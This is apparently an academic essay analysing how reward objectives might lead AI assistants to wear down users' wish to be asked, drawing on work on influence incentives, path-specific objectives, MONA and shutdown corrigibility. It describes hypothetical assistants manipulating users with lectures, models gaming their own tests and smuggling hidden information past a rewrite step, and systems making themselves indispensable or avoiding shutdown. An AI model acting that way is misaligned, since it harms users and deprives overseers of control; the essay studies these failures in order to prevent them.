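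The assistant gets credit for giving Derek the life he wanted, but not for the change in his preferences that comes with it. Something similar could happen with control. Suppose a user with *w* = 5 wants to run an online shop so big that she couldn't approve every order, and the bigger shop would be worth an extra 8 a day to her. By her initial preferences, having the assistant act alone in the big shop is worth 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 a day, while having it ask her in the small one is worth 7, so the assistant should build the big shop. If running it leaves her indifferent to being asked, this counts as an influence incentive, even though the assistant gains nothing from her indifference. It's not obvious that she has grounds for complaint, provided she knew how running the big shop would change her.

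### Judging by what she would have wanted anyway

The natural-shift objective avoids some lock-in by scoring each day with the preferences the user would have had by then with an inactive assistant. Suppose the user who started at *w* = 1 would have read the inbox story anyway. The objective then scores the first three days with *w* = 1 and the other seven with *w* = 5. The best plan is to act alone for three days and then ask, which is worth 3 × 9 + 7 × 7 = 76. The assistant gains nothing by hiding the story, because the last seven days are scored with *w* = 5 whether or not she reads it.

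However, this baseline is awkward for preferences about control. Suppose there is no story, and the assistant itself botches a job on the second day, which raises her *w* to 5. Her *w* would have stayed at 1 if the assistant had been inactive, so the objective still assigns acting alone a value of 9, and the assistant carries on without asking. People learn what it is like to be bypassed by an assistant mostly by using one, and the baseline leaves out that experience. Natural-shift reward also does no better than initial reward with Derek, who would have kept wanting to be a poet if the assistant had done nothing.

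Constrained real-time reward uses real-time reward, but allows only policies under which the user's preference states develop exactly as they would have with an inactive assistant. The ask-or-act assistant has to leave her *w* at 5, so it asks. But the rule forbids honest evidence that would change her preferences, just as it forbids the lecture about successful people. If a truthful log of the past month would lead her to decide that she doesn't mind who accepts her calendar invitations, the assistant can't show it to her. Since θ also includes beliefs, the assistant can't even tell her its error rate if that would change her opinion of the assistant.

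The constraint also applies when the assistant would prevent a change in her preferences. Suppose missing a flight would have made her more protective of her decisions. An assistant that could get her to the airport on time would then have to make her more protective in some other way or let her miss the flight. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, inaction is the only policy the constraint allows.

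### Looking only at today, or choosing a judge

A myopic reward counts only the current step, so how well it discourages the assistant from persuading the user depends on how long a step is. If a step is a single action, the assistant never benefits from persuasion, because the user judges the attempt before it has had any effect on her. If a step is a whole day, the assistant can persuade her in the morning and benefit in the afternoon.

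The original lecture still isn't worth giving, since it makes the day worth 9 − 6 = 3 instead of 7. A remark with the same effect would be worth making if it took less than 2 off the day's value. More generally, one-day planning favours influence that takes less than 3 − *w*₁ off the day's value, where *w*₁ is what her *w* falls to. Rewording a prompt takes off almost nothing, so the assistant would do it if this alone got her *w* below 3 by the afternoon. It would never start a long campaign in which each remark takes something off the day's value and lowers *w* slightly. This gives some protection, but people probably change more often through slow campaigns than through single remarks, and a one-day assistant can still cause slow changes by accident.

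With privileged reward, the designer picks one preference state and judges everything by it. If the designer picks *w* = 5, the assistant asks. If the designer picks *w* = 1, the assistant acts alone from the first day and scores 90, however much the actual user minds. The designer therefore still needs a way to choose *w*. One answer is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. This may be the right ideal, but nobody knows how to measure a user's *w* under those conditions.

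Developers can also adopt a privileged state without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues point out that reward learning from many people in many states of mind can produce a fixed mixture of their preferences. If half the raters have *w* = 5 and half have *w* = 1, a model that averaged them would use *w* = 3 for everyone. It would rate asking and acting alone equally, although none of the raters do.

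Initial, natural-shift and privileged reward fix the judge in advance, so their ranking of plans doesn't depend on *b*, the share of *w* that the user experiences as pleasure at being asked. This is a big advantage, because her choices can't reveal *b*. For a judge with *w* = 5, moving from *b* = 0 to *b* = 1 adds 50 to every ten-day plan. Asking goes from 70 to 120, acting alone from 50 to 100, and persuading her first from 44 to 94, so the ranking stays the same. Under final reward, the assistant's incentives do depend on *b*. With *b* = 1, asking scores 120 and persuading her first scores 94, so the assistant would no longer have an incentive to lower her *w*, and would gain by raising it.

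### Giving every version of her a veto

ParetoUD evaluates each policy according to every preference state the person could reach, rather than choosing one. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that the policy is at least as good as an inactive assistant according to all of those states. If *V*θ(π) is the expected total of *r*(*t*, θ) under policy π, then π must satisfy *V*θ(π) ≥ *V*θ(inactive) for every θ. The "Pareto" part then removes any passing policy if an alternative is at least as good according to every state and better according to at least one.

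ParetoUD never requires comparing one state's points with another's, so it avoids assuming that a point of satisfaction means the same before and after a change. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook would prefer that the assistant had encouraged cooking, and Taylor the teacher would prefer that it had encouraged teaching, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits the assistant to encourage either career and forbids it to do nothing.

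For the ask-or-act user, the totals are:

| Plan | Judged by *w* = 5 | Judged by *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every day | 70 | 70 |
| Act alone every day | 50 | 90 |
| Persuade her, then act alone | 44 | 84 |

Suppose the inactive assistant means having no assistant, so the jobs don't get done, and this is worth 0. Then all three plans are unambiguously desirable. ParetoUD rules out persuading her, because both judges prefer that the assistant act alone without persuading her first. It permits asking, acting alone even while she still minds being bypassed, and any mixture of the two, and it doesn't choose between them.

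If the baseline is instead an assistant that asks, a plan must be worth at least 70 to both judges to pass. Each day of acting alone loses 2 points under *w* = 5, so the only plan that passes is to ask every day.

Carroll and colleagues mean the comparison to be with a world without the system. That makes sense for someone's first assistant, but less so for an update to an assistant that already checks with users, because they will compare the new version with the one they had. *Constructive Alignment* argues that the right baseline depends on the context, so a tutoring system might be compared with a human tutor. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant might be compared with a good human assistant, who checks about some things and does the rest without asking. This seems sensible, but someone still has to decide what a good human assistant would check.

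The baseline that asks also has a drawback, because it gives a veto to versions of the user who may never exist. A user with *w* = 1 who is sick of prompts will still get them every day, as long as some policy could have raised her *w* to 5. *Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD as so conservative that it would often recommend inaction in real situations.

### Being content with less control

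None of these objectives depends on how a person's *w* fell. Philosophers have long debated the closely related question of whether people can become freer by wanting less.

Isaiah Berlin rejected the idea that people are free if nothing frustrates their desires, which would mean that a prisoner could become free by learning to want to stay in the cell. He compared freedom to having open doors, and thought that a closed door makes a person less free even if they don't want to go through it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined what he called adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person intending it. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour.

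Philip Pettit extends Berlin's argument. He imagines that all the doors are open, but only because a doorkeeper happens to like you. If that were enough for freedom, you could make yourself free by flattering the doorkeeper. Pettit finds this as absurd as calling a contented prisoner free, and concludes that you are free only if the doors don't depend on a doorkeeper's goodwill to stay open.

Applied to assistants, the argument implies that a user's control doesn't depend on *w*. If the stop command doesn't work, neither a user with *w* = 1 nor a user with *w* = 5 can use it to stop the assistant. Pettit's version covers a different user, who can't stop her assistant but has learned to word her requests so carefully that it never does anything she dislikes. She gets what she wants only as long as the assistant responds to her wording.

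This shows only that the user's contentment doesn't prove she has lost nothing. She may not be worse off, since people often give up freedom for other things, and often for good reasons. How much the loss matters depends on what kind of preference *w* is. If *w* is simply a taste, like preferring window seats, a person who loses both the taste and the window seat may have nothing left to regret. If *w* is partly a response to something valuable, such as running one's own life, then she has lost that thing whether or not she still cares about it.

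Low *w* in particular is somewhat suspect. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about obedience and speaking up for themselves, which are closely related to *w*. Power is also unequal between a person and the company behind her assistant. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) raises the general worry that, if a system's operation shapes people's preferences, satisfying their revealed preferences "shapes people rather than serving them". That seems too strong, since a good teacher does both, but such shaping does make users' satisfaction weaker evidence of good service.

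### A considered wish to delegate

A woman with a demanding job and a sick parent might never want to hear about another insurance claim. She has thought about this and would like her assistant to handle them all. Her *w* for insurance claims is zero, so she loses 3 points for each unnecessary question and gains nothing she values.

An assistant that refused in order to protect a freedom she doesn't want to use would be treating her like a child. It would also be overriding her decision about what to spend her attention on, which is itself a way of exercising control. She may have given up some control, but Berlin's argument doesn't count against her, because she never claimed to have kept it all. But an observer can't tell her apart from a user whose assistant has worn them down.

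Considered wishes can also conflict with later ones. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. A user could delegate control in the same way by saying "don't ask me, even if I complain". Appealing to self-determination doesn't settle what to do when the user complains, because the instruction and the complaint are both her own. For control, though, there is a good reason to side with the complaint, since wrongly heeding it leads to some unwanted prompts, while wrongly ignoring it leaves her with an assistant she can't stop.

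In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. On this view, an aligned system must avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

The objectives above tend to fail in one of two ways. Final and real-time reward can lead an assistant to wear down a user's desire for control. Initial and constrained real-time reward can lead it to keep her preferences from changing, for instance by withholding evidence that would have reassured her. Ammann's requirement is hard to dispute, but we can't apply it without knowing which changes are legitimate.

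### The same numbers with a kinder story

Carroll and colleagues give a simple argument that a better formula won't settle whose preferences should count. They reuse the example in which the system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, changing only the story. In the new story, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. After working out, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she's tired.

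Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. If a system could face either case, any objective based only on the numbers would make it act the same way in both, so by those intuitions the objective must be wrong in at least one. The obvious objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument partly relies on such omissions, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant information from people in practice.

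In a kinder version of the ask-or-act example, the user checks everything compulsively and is miserable about it. With her assistant's help, she works through an unpleasant exercise for people who can't let go of control, which lowers her reward by 6. Afterwards her *w* is 1, and she can let the assistant handle things. Over ten days this is worth 84 by real-time reward, 44 by her initial preferences and 84 by her final ones, the same scores as the lecture about successful people. Most of us would want an assistant to offer the exercise but not give the lecture, so we need to look at how the change happens as well as how it affects the score.

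### Testing the criteria on one user

Suppose a user started the year with *w* = 5 and approved every action. The assistant has done good work all year, and she has stopped checking it and no longer minds when it acts without asking. It is easy to justify that she stopped checking, because she gains less from checking a reliable assistant. It is harder to say whether it's all right that she no longer minds.

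A natural criterion is that a change in preferences should count only if accurate information produced it. This excludes the change produced by the lecture, which told the user nothing true and relevant. It allows the growth in this user's trust, since a year of good results is accurate information about how well the assistant decides. But those results don't show how much it matters that she makes the decisions herself. The most relevant evidence on that is probably her experience of living with someone else's decisions. She has had a year of it, which counts in favour of her present view, but she has no recent experience of deciding for herself. The assistant also had some influence over what she saw. It could have reported every success immediately and saved the failures for a monthly summary without saying anything false.

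Requiring that she can undo the change doesn't distinguish her from the user who got the lecture, because both can turn the approval setting back on. She also has to want to turn it on, and that is what has changed. Even if she does, after a year without practice she may no longer be able to judge what she is approving, so the prompts would give her little control. Reversibility is still worth having because it limits the damage if the change was a mistake. It also reduces what an assistant can gain by influencing people, since a user who might change back is a less dependable source of high scores.

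*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI system may change someone's preferences. A speed limit would have to be very low to rule out the change in this user, whose *w* fell by 4 points in a year, or about 0.01 a day. A limit on the total change would rule it out, but it would also rule out the compulsive checker's change.

The same paper divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and values, and proposes limiting the conflict between them. If *D*ₜ measures how much the layers disagree at time *t*, the discounted sum of *D*ₜ over the whole interaction must stay below some tolerance. This limit would flag a user who likes getting fewer prompts at the end of a long day but still thinks of herself as someone who runs her own affairs. It would be less likely to flag her if her self-image had changed too, because the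 layers would agree again. A thorough change can therefore go unflagged more easily than a partial one, which is worrying if the aim is to prevent manipulation.

The most promising criterion is the person's own endorsement. Carroll and colleagues trace it to philosophical work on "nudges", which are institutions' attempts to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) consider a nudge legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by their own judgment. Richard Pettigrew (2022) objects that manipulation can produce that judgment, and suggests that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this idea from single nudges to whole policies.

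The user approves after her year with the assistant, but the user who got the lecture also approves, and now prefers that plan to being asked every day. *Constructive Alignment* describes psychological findings that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Someone who turned off approvals in March may like the arrangement in December partly because she chose it.

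Approval beforehand is more informative. The lecture fails this part of the test because, by the user's original preferences, it is worse than being asked every day. Pettigrew allows people to give some weight to the values they will have at other times, so the earlier user might take her later view into account, but the lecture would come out ahead only if she gave that view more than 65% of the weight (0.35 × 44 + 0.65 × 84 = 70).

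Nobody asked the other user in January whether she approved of the change, and her answer might have depended on the wording. She might well have been happy to stop checking if the assistant proved reliable, but unhappy to become someone who doesn't mind being bypassed, even though both describe what happened. Requiring approval beforehand can also block good changes. The compulsive checker might refuse the exercise at first and later be grateful that somebody talked her into it.

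People's answers are also noisy, which is a practical problem. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often for harder comparisons. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and consider fewer features of the patients. For others, the changes looked more like noise.

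People's answers about control might be more or less stable than their answers about kidneys. If each answer went against a person's real view 10% of the time, someone who really approves both before and after would fail the two-part test 19% of the time, and someone who really objects beforehand and approves afterwards would pass it 9% of the time. Asking repeatedly would reduce these errors, but it would mean more prompts for people who may already be tired of them.

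Keswani and colleagues think alignment methods should follow changes in people's preferences that come from exposure and reflection, and ignore those that come from fatigue or lapses of attention. They add that methods based on people's choices are bad at identifying how and why preferences changed. The year-long user could have reached *w* = 1 by reflecting on what she wants to spend her life deciding, or by getting so tired of prompts that she stopped thinking about it. Her approvals would look much the same either way.

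On balance, approval before and after seems the best of these criteria, with reversibility as a backup. But even when a user's change in preferences meets both, they don't show why the assistant did good work. It might have done good work all year because that was worth 10 a day to her, or because that was the easiest way to stop her minding the loss of control. Her year would have been the same in either case, and she could truthfully have given the same answers about it. The difference would show only if an assistant with the second motive found an easier way to stop her minding.

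## Theory: removing the incentive and keeping the person in control

A designer who can't infer an assistant's motives from its behaviour can still try to build one that has no reason to lower *w*. One approach is to exclude any gain that comes through *w* from the assistant's objective. Another is to make sure the user can always stop the assistant, whatever its objective. Researchers have worked out both approaches in some detail, mostly for recommender systems and shutdown buttons. Applying them to *w* reveals gaps that matter less in those cases.

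### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows a system's decision, the things the decision affects and the reward, with arrows for cause and effect. For the ask-or-act assistant, which can lecture its user into minding less when it acts alone, three arrows are enough:

- action → *w*, because the lecture changes how much she minds
- *w* → reward, because how much she minds affects the day's score
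- action → reward, because the job is worth something whatever her *w* is

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an "instrumental control incentive". The test starts with a plan that is best for the system and gives one variable the value it would have had under some other action, leaving everything else as it is in the plan. If this changes the expected reward for every best plan, the system has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. The ask-or-act assistant's best ten-day plan is to lecture her at once and then act alone, which scores 84. The same plan with her *w* put back to 5 scores 44, so 40 of the 84 points come from the change in *w*.

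The system must also be able to affect the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) added this requirement because, under an older definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if the program had no way to do so.

Everitt and colleagues proved that an instrumental control incentive on a variable is possible if and only if the diagram has a directed path from the action to the reward that passes through that variable. When there is such a path, whether the incentive is present depends on the numbers. Here the path is action → *w* → reward.

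This is useful for *w* because the test doesn't depend on *b* (the share of *w* that is pleasure at being asked), which the user's choices can't reveal. The path exists whether the assistant gains by lowering *w* or by raising it, so the test can't show which way the assistant would push or how hard.

An instrumental control incentive is also narrower than the influence incentive that Carroll and colleagues define. If every best plan happens to lower *w* but the reward doesn't depend on *w*, there is an influence incentive but no instrumental control incentive as Everitt and colleagues define it.

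### Cutting the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the path for "delicate" parts of the world. A delicate variable is "subtle", meaning it's hard to write down a reward for it, and "manipulable", meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Their examples include political beliefs and the market price of an asset. *w* seems to be both subtle and manipulable, since nobody has a good rule for how much a person ought to mind being bypassed, and a lecture can lower it.

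A path-specific objective scores an action as follows:

1. Choose a default action, and estimate how *w* would develop after it.
2. Simulate what would follow from the action under consideration, but give *w* its default values throughout.
3. Score the simulated outcome.

The assistant then takes the action with the highest score. This makes it indifferent to what happens to *w*, whereas a penalty on preference shifts would encourage it to hold *w* in place.

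If the default is to ask, the ask-or-act user's *w* stays at 5 in every simulation, so each plan gets the score that her original preferences would give it. The assistant asks regardless of *b*, and adding the lecture would only lower a plan's score by 6 points.

Like natural-shift reward, this uses the preferences she would have had anyway as its standard, but it avoids one of that objective's problems. Farquhar and colleagues start the default from the user's actual state at each new decision. If the assistant botches a job and her *w* jumps from 1 to 5, the next decision starts from 5 and the assistant begins to ask, whereas under natural-shift reward it would have carried on without asking.

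As under natural-shift reward, the assistant has no reason to hide a news story that might raise her *w*.

Starting afresh also has a drawback. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a robot that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes them in. A robot that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long way. But if it acts at random one time in ten, and one of those actions pushes the person in, it then takes the short way because the path is clear. Farquhar and colleagues think we often want this kind of flexibility. But an assistant that treats its user's *w* as delicate and lowers it by accident will then act without asking.

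### Influence without an incentive

Accidents of this kind could be common. Take the user whose *w* falls by half a point each time the assistant bypasses her for an urgent job. A path-specific assistant never has an instrumental control incentive on her *w*, but after five urgent days it stops asking her on ordinary days too, as a short-sighted assistant would.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variable to be "stable" as well, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to have bad effects on it. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. A person's wish to be asked is probably less protected, since one assistant may handle most of the decisions she delegates, and hardly anyone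 is urging her to keep making them herself.

Their main experiment, which shows how much difference stability makes, uses a simulation built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks recommend articles and get a reward of 1 for each click. Each click makes that type of user visit more often. Seeing a type of article also makes users like it slightly more. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst ones. Over 2,000 steps, this selection favours networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

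Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate but not loyalty, since winning people over with good service seems fine. They changed the score used for selection in three ways, calculating it as if tastes had:

- stayed as they were at the start
- developed as they would under random recommendations
- followed a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at each step

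Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in tastes compared with ordinary training, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy fell very little, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still drifted under all three versions, and even when recommendations were completely random. Accurate recommenders caused faster drift because they kept showing people the same topics.

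Cutting the path helped, even though the simulated tastes were unstable by design. But those tastes were for topics, and no simulated user had any view about control. Finding out whether *w* drifts in a similar way would require studying people.

The choice of default also matters. Suppose the assistant decides once how it will work for the next ten days, and the user's *w* falls by half a point each time it acts without asking her. If the default is to ask, her *w* stays at 5 in the simulation, and acting alone scores 50 against 70 for asking. If the default is to act alone, her simulated *w* falls from 5 on the first day to 0.5 on the tenth, and acting alone scores 72.5, so the assistant acts alone. It passes the graphical test with either default, because the default *w* doesn't depend on what it chooses. A company could easily choose the wrong default by using its current product.

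### Variables that move together

Removing a system's incentive to influence one thing about a person may not be enough if it still gains from influencing something related. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) describe a mobile game in which a system matches a new player against a stronger one with an expensive sword. The new player loses, overrates the sword and buys it. To remove the incentive to change the player's opinion of the sword, a designer could reward the system for what the player would have bought with their original opinion. But the match also teaches the player about the game. If knowledge and opinions change together, a system that still gains from changing the player's knowledge can learn to behave as if it were targeting their opinions.

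Trust is a neighbour of this kind for *w*. If only *w* is delicate, the assistant still gains when its user trusts it more, and the messages that raise trust most might also lower *w*. The designer could treat trust as delicate too, but this would remove the assistant's incentive to show the user an honest record of its mistakes as well as its incentive to reassure her falsely.

The team that developed the diagrams agreed in a reply that a system can influence a variable without having an incentive to control it. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name for this reason.

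Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar designs, gives an example in the comments of what the method does achieve. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click a cat post half the time. They click the first panda post 40% of the time, but if they do, they like pandas so much that they click the rest. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. A recommender that ignores the change in taste estimates about 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats. But Holtman points out that if every available post changes people's opinions, the recommender will change them whichever ones it shows.

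### What experiments can't measure

To use a path-specific objective, a designer has to estimate what would happen if an action had its usual effects on everything except *w*. Farquhar and colleagues report that experiments can't generally reveal this for effects beyond a single time step.

Suppose the assistant clears a user's inbox on Monday without asking. How well her Tuesday goes depends partly on the clear inbox, which should count towards Monday's score, and partly on her *w*, which the clear inbox may have changed. The effect of that change shouldn't count. So the designer needs to know how Tuesday would go if she had a clear inbox but her *w* had developed as if she didn't. A trial can randomise who gets a clear inbox, but it can't put anyone in both conditions at once. The designer can calculate the answer in a simulation, or make extra assumptions about how people respond. Either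 way, the quality of the objective depends on how accurate the model of the user is, and building that model requires measuring *w*.

An easier approximation is to model how people judge things before the system has influenced them much, then use that model, without updating it, to evaluate the system. Everitt and colleagues suggest this for recommenders, using a model of how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone. Holtman objects that data from one post per user is so limited that recommendations might get much worse. A company could train an assistant only on ratings from people's first week with it, but new users know the least about what it's like to have an assistant act for them.

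### Approval in place of later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same graphical analysis to trained language models. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it credit for later rewards. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the current step and the overseer's approval, but not on later states or rewards.

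In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did well on those tests but badly on hidden ones. Training with MONA led to lower scores on the model's own tests but better code.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own rewritten version. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten version with ordinary training, but not with MONA.

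MONA should offer some protection against slow campaigns to lower *w*. If the ask-or-act assistant lectures its user on Monday, the higher scores from Tuesday onwards don't reinforce the lecture, so training encourages lecturing only if the overseer approves of it. The overseer has to judge the plan, not its outcome. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based approval on the results of running a frozen copy of the model, the smuggling came back.

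MONA doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate the approver within a single step. If the approver is the user, a single request for feedback could manipulate her by making her feel fussy for wanting prompts. MONA may also make a system less capable, since the system won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

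### Paying the system not to care

Older proposals dealt with the off switch. Under "utility indifference", which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, a system that shuts down gets the reward it would have expected if it had kept running. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that the system may still gain by avoiding states where someone can press the switch, if the reward for shutting down equals what the system expects once it has reached such a state.

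The same idea works for *w*, at least in theory. When the lecture lowers the ask-or-act user's *w* from 5 to 1, the daily score rises from 7 to 9, so we subtract 2 from every day after the change. Lecturing her now scores 10 × 7 − 6 = 64, against 70 for asking, so the assistant doesn't lecture her. If her *w* falls to 1 for some other reason, the assistant switches to acting alone, which scores 7 after the subtraction, while asking scores 5.

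But suppose a remark would lower her *w* without any loss to her. Making the remark and then acting alone scores 70, the same as asking, so the assistant has no reason to avoid it. If the remark also saved her a few seconds, the assistant would make it.

Carey and Everitt give an example with the same weakness. A system can manipulate its operator and, for unrelated reasons, gets a little reward for doing so. Utility indifference leads it to manipulate the operator and then obey whatever instruction follows. The manipulated operator sometimes doesn't ask for a shutdown they need. On average the operator gets −0.25, compared with 0 if the system had shut down.

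Utility indifference also leads a system to plan as if no shutdown instruction will come, so the system has no reason to maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, or to avoid creating helper programs that won't stop when it does. "Causal indifference", which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, addresses this by having the system plan both for a world in which someone tells it to stop and for one in which nobody does, as if its actions had no effect on which one occurs. This is a path-specific objective that cuts the path from the system's action to the person's instruction. Applied to *w*, it would give an assistant reason to keep the approval prompts working for a user who doesn't currently want them. Causal indifference still gives the system no reason to keep people properly informed, and it leads to the same manipulation in Carey and Everitt's example.

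*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes another way to achieve indifference. In its example, a robot at the door of a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people who are old enough to drink. Later it earns reward for serving drinks to people with wristbands, so it gives one to everybody. But human staff check the IDs of 1% of the people the robot hasn't checked. If the drinks reward depends only on the results of those human checks, the robot gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

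This works because the robot can't change anyone's age. A company could similarly have an interviewer ask one user in a hundred how much she minds being bypassed, but the interviewer would be measuring *w* after any influence the assistant had on it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt also start from the person's side and ask what has to be true for her to stay in control. In their model, the system acts, the person may ask it to shut down, and the system then decides whether to comply. Besides vigilance, they require obedience and caution. Obedience means that the system always shuts down when asked, along with any other agents it has created. Caution means that a shutdown leaves her no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline, set at 0.

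If all three hold, her expected result from using the system is at least 0. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, she asks for shutdown (vigilance) and the system shuts down (obedience). Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So on average she does at least as well as if the system always shut down, which caution guarantees would give her at least 0.

Caution is meant to stop a system from making itself indispensable. Suppose an assistant has tangled its user's accounts so badly that stopping it would leave her at −20, while letting it continue would leave her at −5. A vigilant user would let it continue, but she would still be worse off than if she had never had it.

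Carey and Everitt also connect these conditions to Alexander Turner's idea of non-obstruction. To test whether a person is in control, we ask what would happen if she wanted something else. A policy is non-obstructive for a given set of possible changes in her values and behaviour if, under every change in the set, she does at least as well with the policy as she would by shutting the system down. They prove in Theorem 14 that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that doesn't undermine vigilance. The argument above shows that an obedient policy that ensures vigilance is non-obstructive in this sense. To prove the converse, they take any lapse in obedience or vigilance, however rare, and construct a person who would suffer so much from it that she would have been better off shutting the system down.

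Serving someone's values doesn't guarantee any of this. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot with a policy they call "manipulate-invert". It manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It shuts down exactly when she would really want it to. But if all she wants is for the chatbot to do as she says, her result is −1, while shutting down would have given 0. A user whose *w* is zero loses nothing under this policy, but it's very bad for a user whose *w* is high.

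### When the utility contains a changeable *w*

Vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this makes them hard to check. A designer who knew that utility could maximise it and would have much less need for the person's instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, tools that detect lying, and penalties for large or irreversible effects. These could help keep the person informed, but they don't determine which utility to use when the system can change it.

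Suppose a user minds being bypassed so much that her *w* is 12. An assistant that acts alone is worth −2 a day to her, so she would stop it. On the first day, the assistant asks, does the job properly and gives her the lecture, which is worth 7 − 6 = 1 to her. Her *w* falls to 1. She then decides whether to let it act alone for the other nine days.

If we put her new *w* into her utility, the policy meets all three conditions. Acting alone is worth 9 a day, so a vigilant user has no reason to stop the assistant. If she did, it would obey, and she would still be 1 point ahead. The lecture alone would have violated caution because it leaves her at −6, but one good day's work makes up for it. This fits Carey and Everitt's remark that a system can get away with some manipulation if it also does enough good.

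If we use her original *w*, the next nine days are worth −18 and stopping is worth 0. She should ask for shutdown but doesn't, so the policy fails on vigilance. The mathematics works equally well with either *w*, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

Theorem 14 doesn't settle it either, because it covers only changes that leave the person vigilant. If her *w* had stayed at 12 but the lecture had still persuaded her not to object, she wouldn't have been vigilant, so the theorem wouldn't cover her.

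A designer might decide to always use the original *w*. That rules out the lecture for this user, but not for the ask-or-act user, whose *w* starts at 5. By her original preferences, an assistant that acts alone is worth 5 a day, which is better than stopping it. Vigilance therefore never requires her to ask for shutdown, so the assistant can lecture her on the first day and act alone for the next nine. By her original preferences, those ten days are worth 1 + 9 × 5 = 46, compared with 70 if the assistant asks her every day.

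The conditions guarantee that she does at least as well as the baseline, and 46 is far above it. To protect her *w*, she would need a way to tell the assistant to carry on but keep asking, and she can't do that with a shutdown button.

### Replies and extensions from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly looked for other ways to get obedience. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward function can meet all of the corrigibility conditions inspired by Soares and colleagues. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Nayebi's alternative as a "lexicographic" framework that doesn't require the system to be uncertain about what people want. Its objectives have a strict order, so no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. This could keep an assistant from sacrificing its user's ability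 to stop it just to save a few minutes. The framework would protect *w* only if a higher objective covered it.

*The Oversight Game* itself doesn't try to learn the person's preferences, and asks instead when to use a limited capacity for human oversight.

Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this as a route to shutdown that doesn't require uncertainty about the goal. Such an agent wouldn't give anything up to avoid being switched off. But it can still prefer one run to another of the same length, and among ten-day runs, real-time reward ranks the lecture (84) above asking (70).

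*The Veto Variable* also considers agents that treat their goal as settled and see human intervention, including a veto, as mere interference. These agents would have a stronger incentive to lower *w*, since a user who minds less will presumably veto less. The paper acknowledges a possible reply from Paul Christiano that training a system to defer and penalising it for avoiding shutdown might make deference stable.

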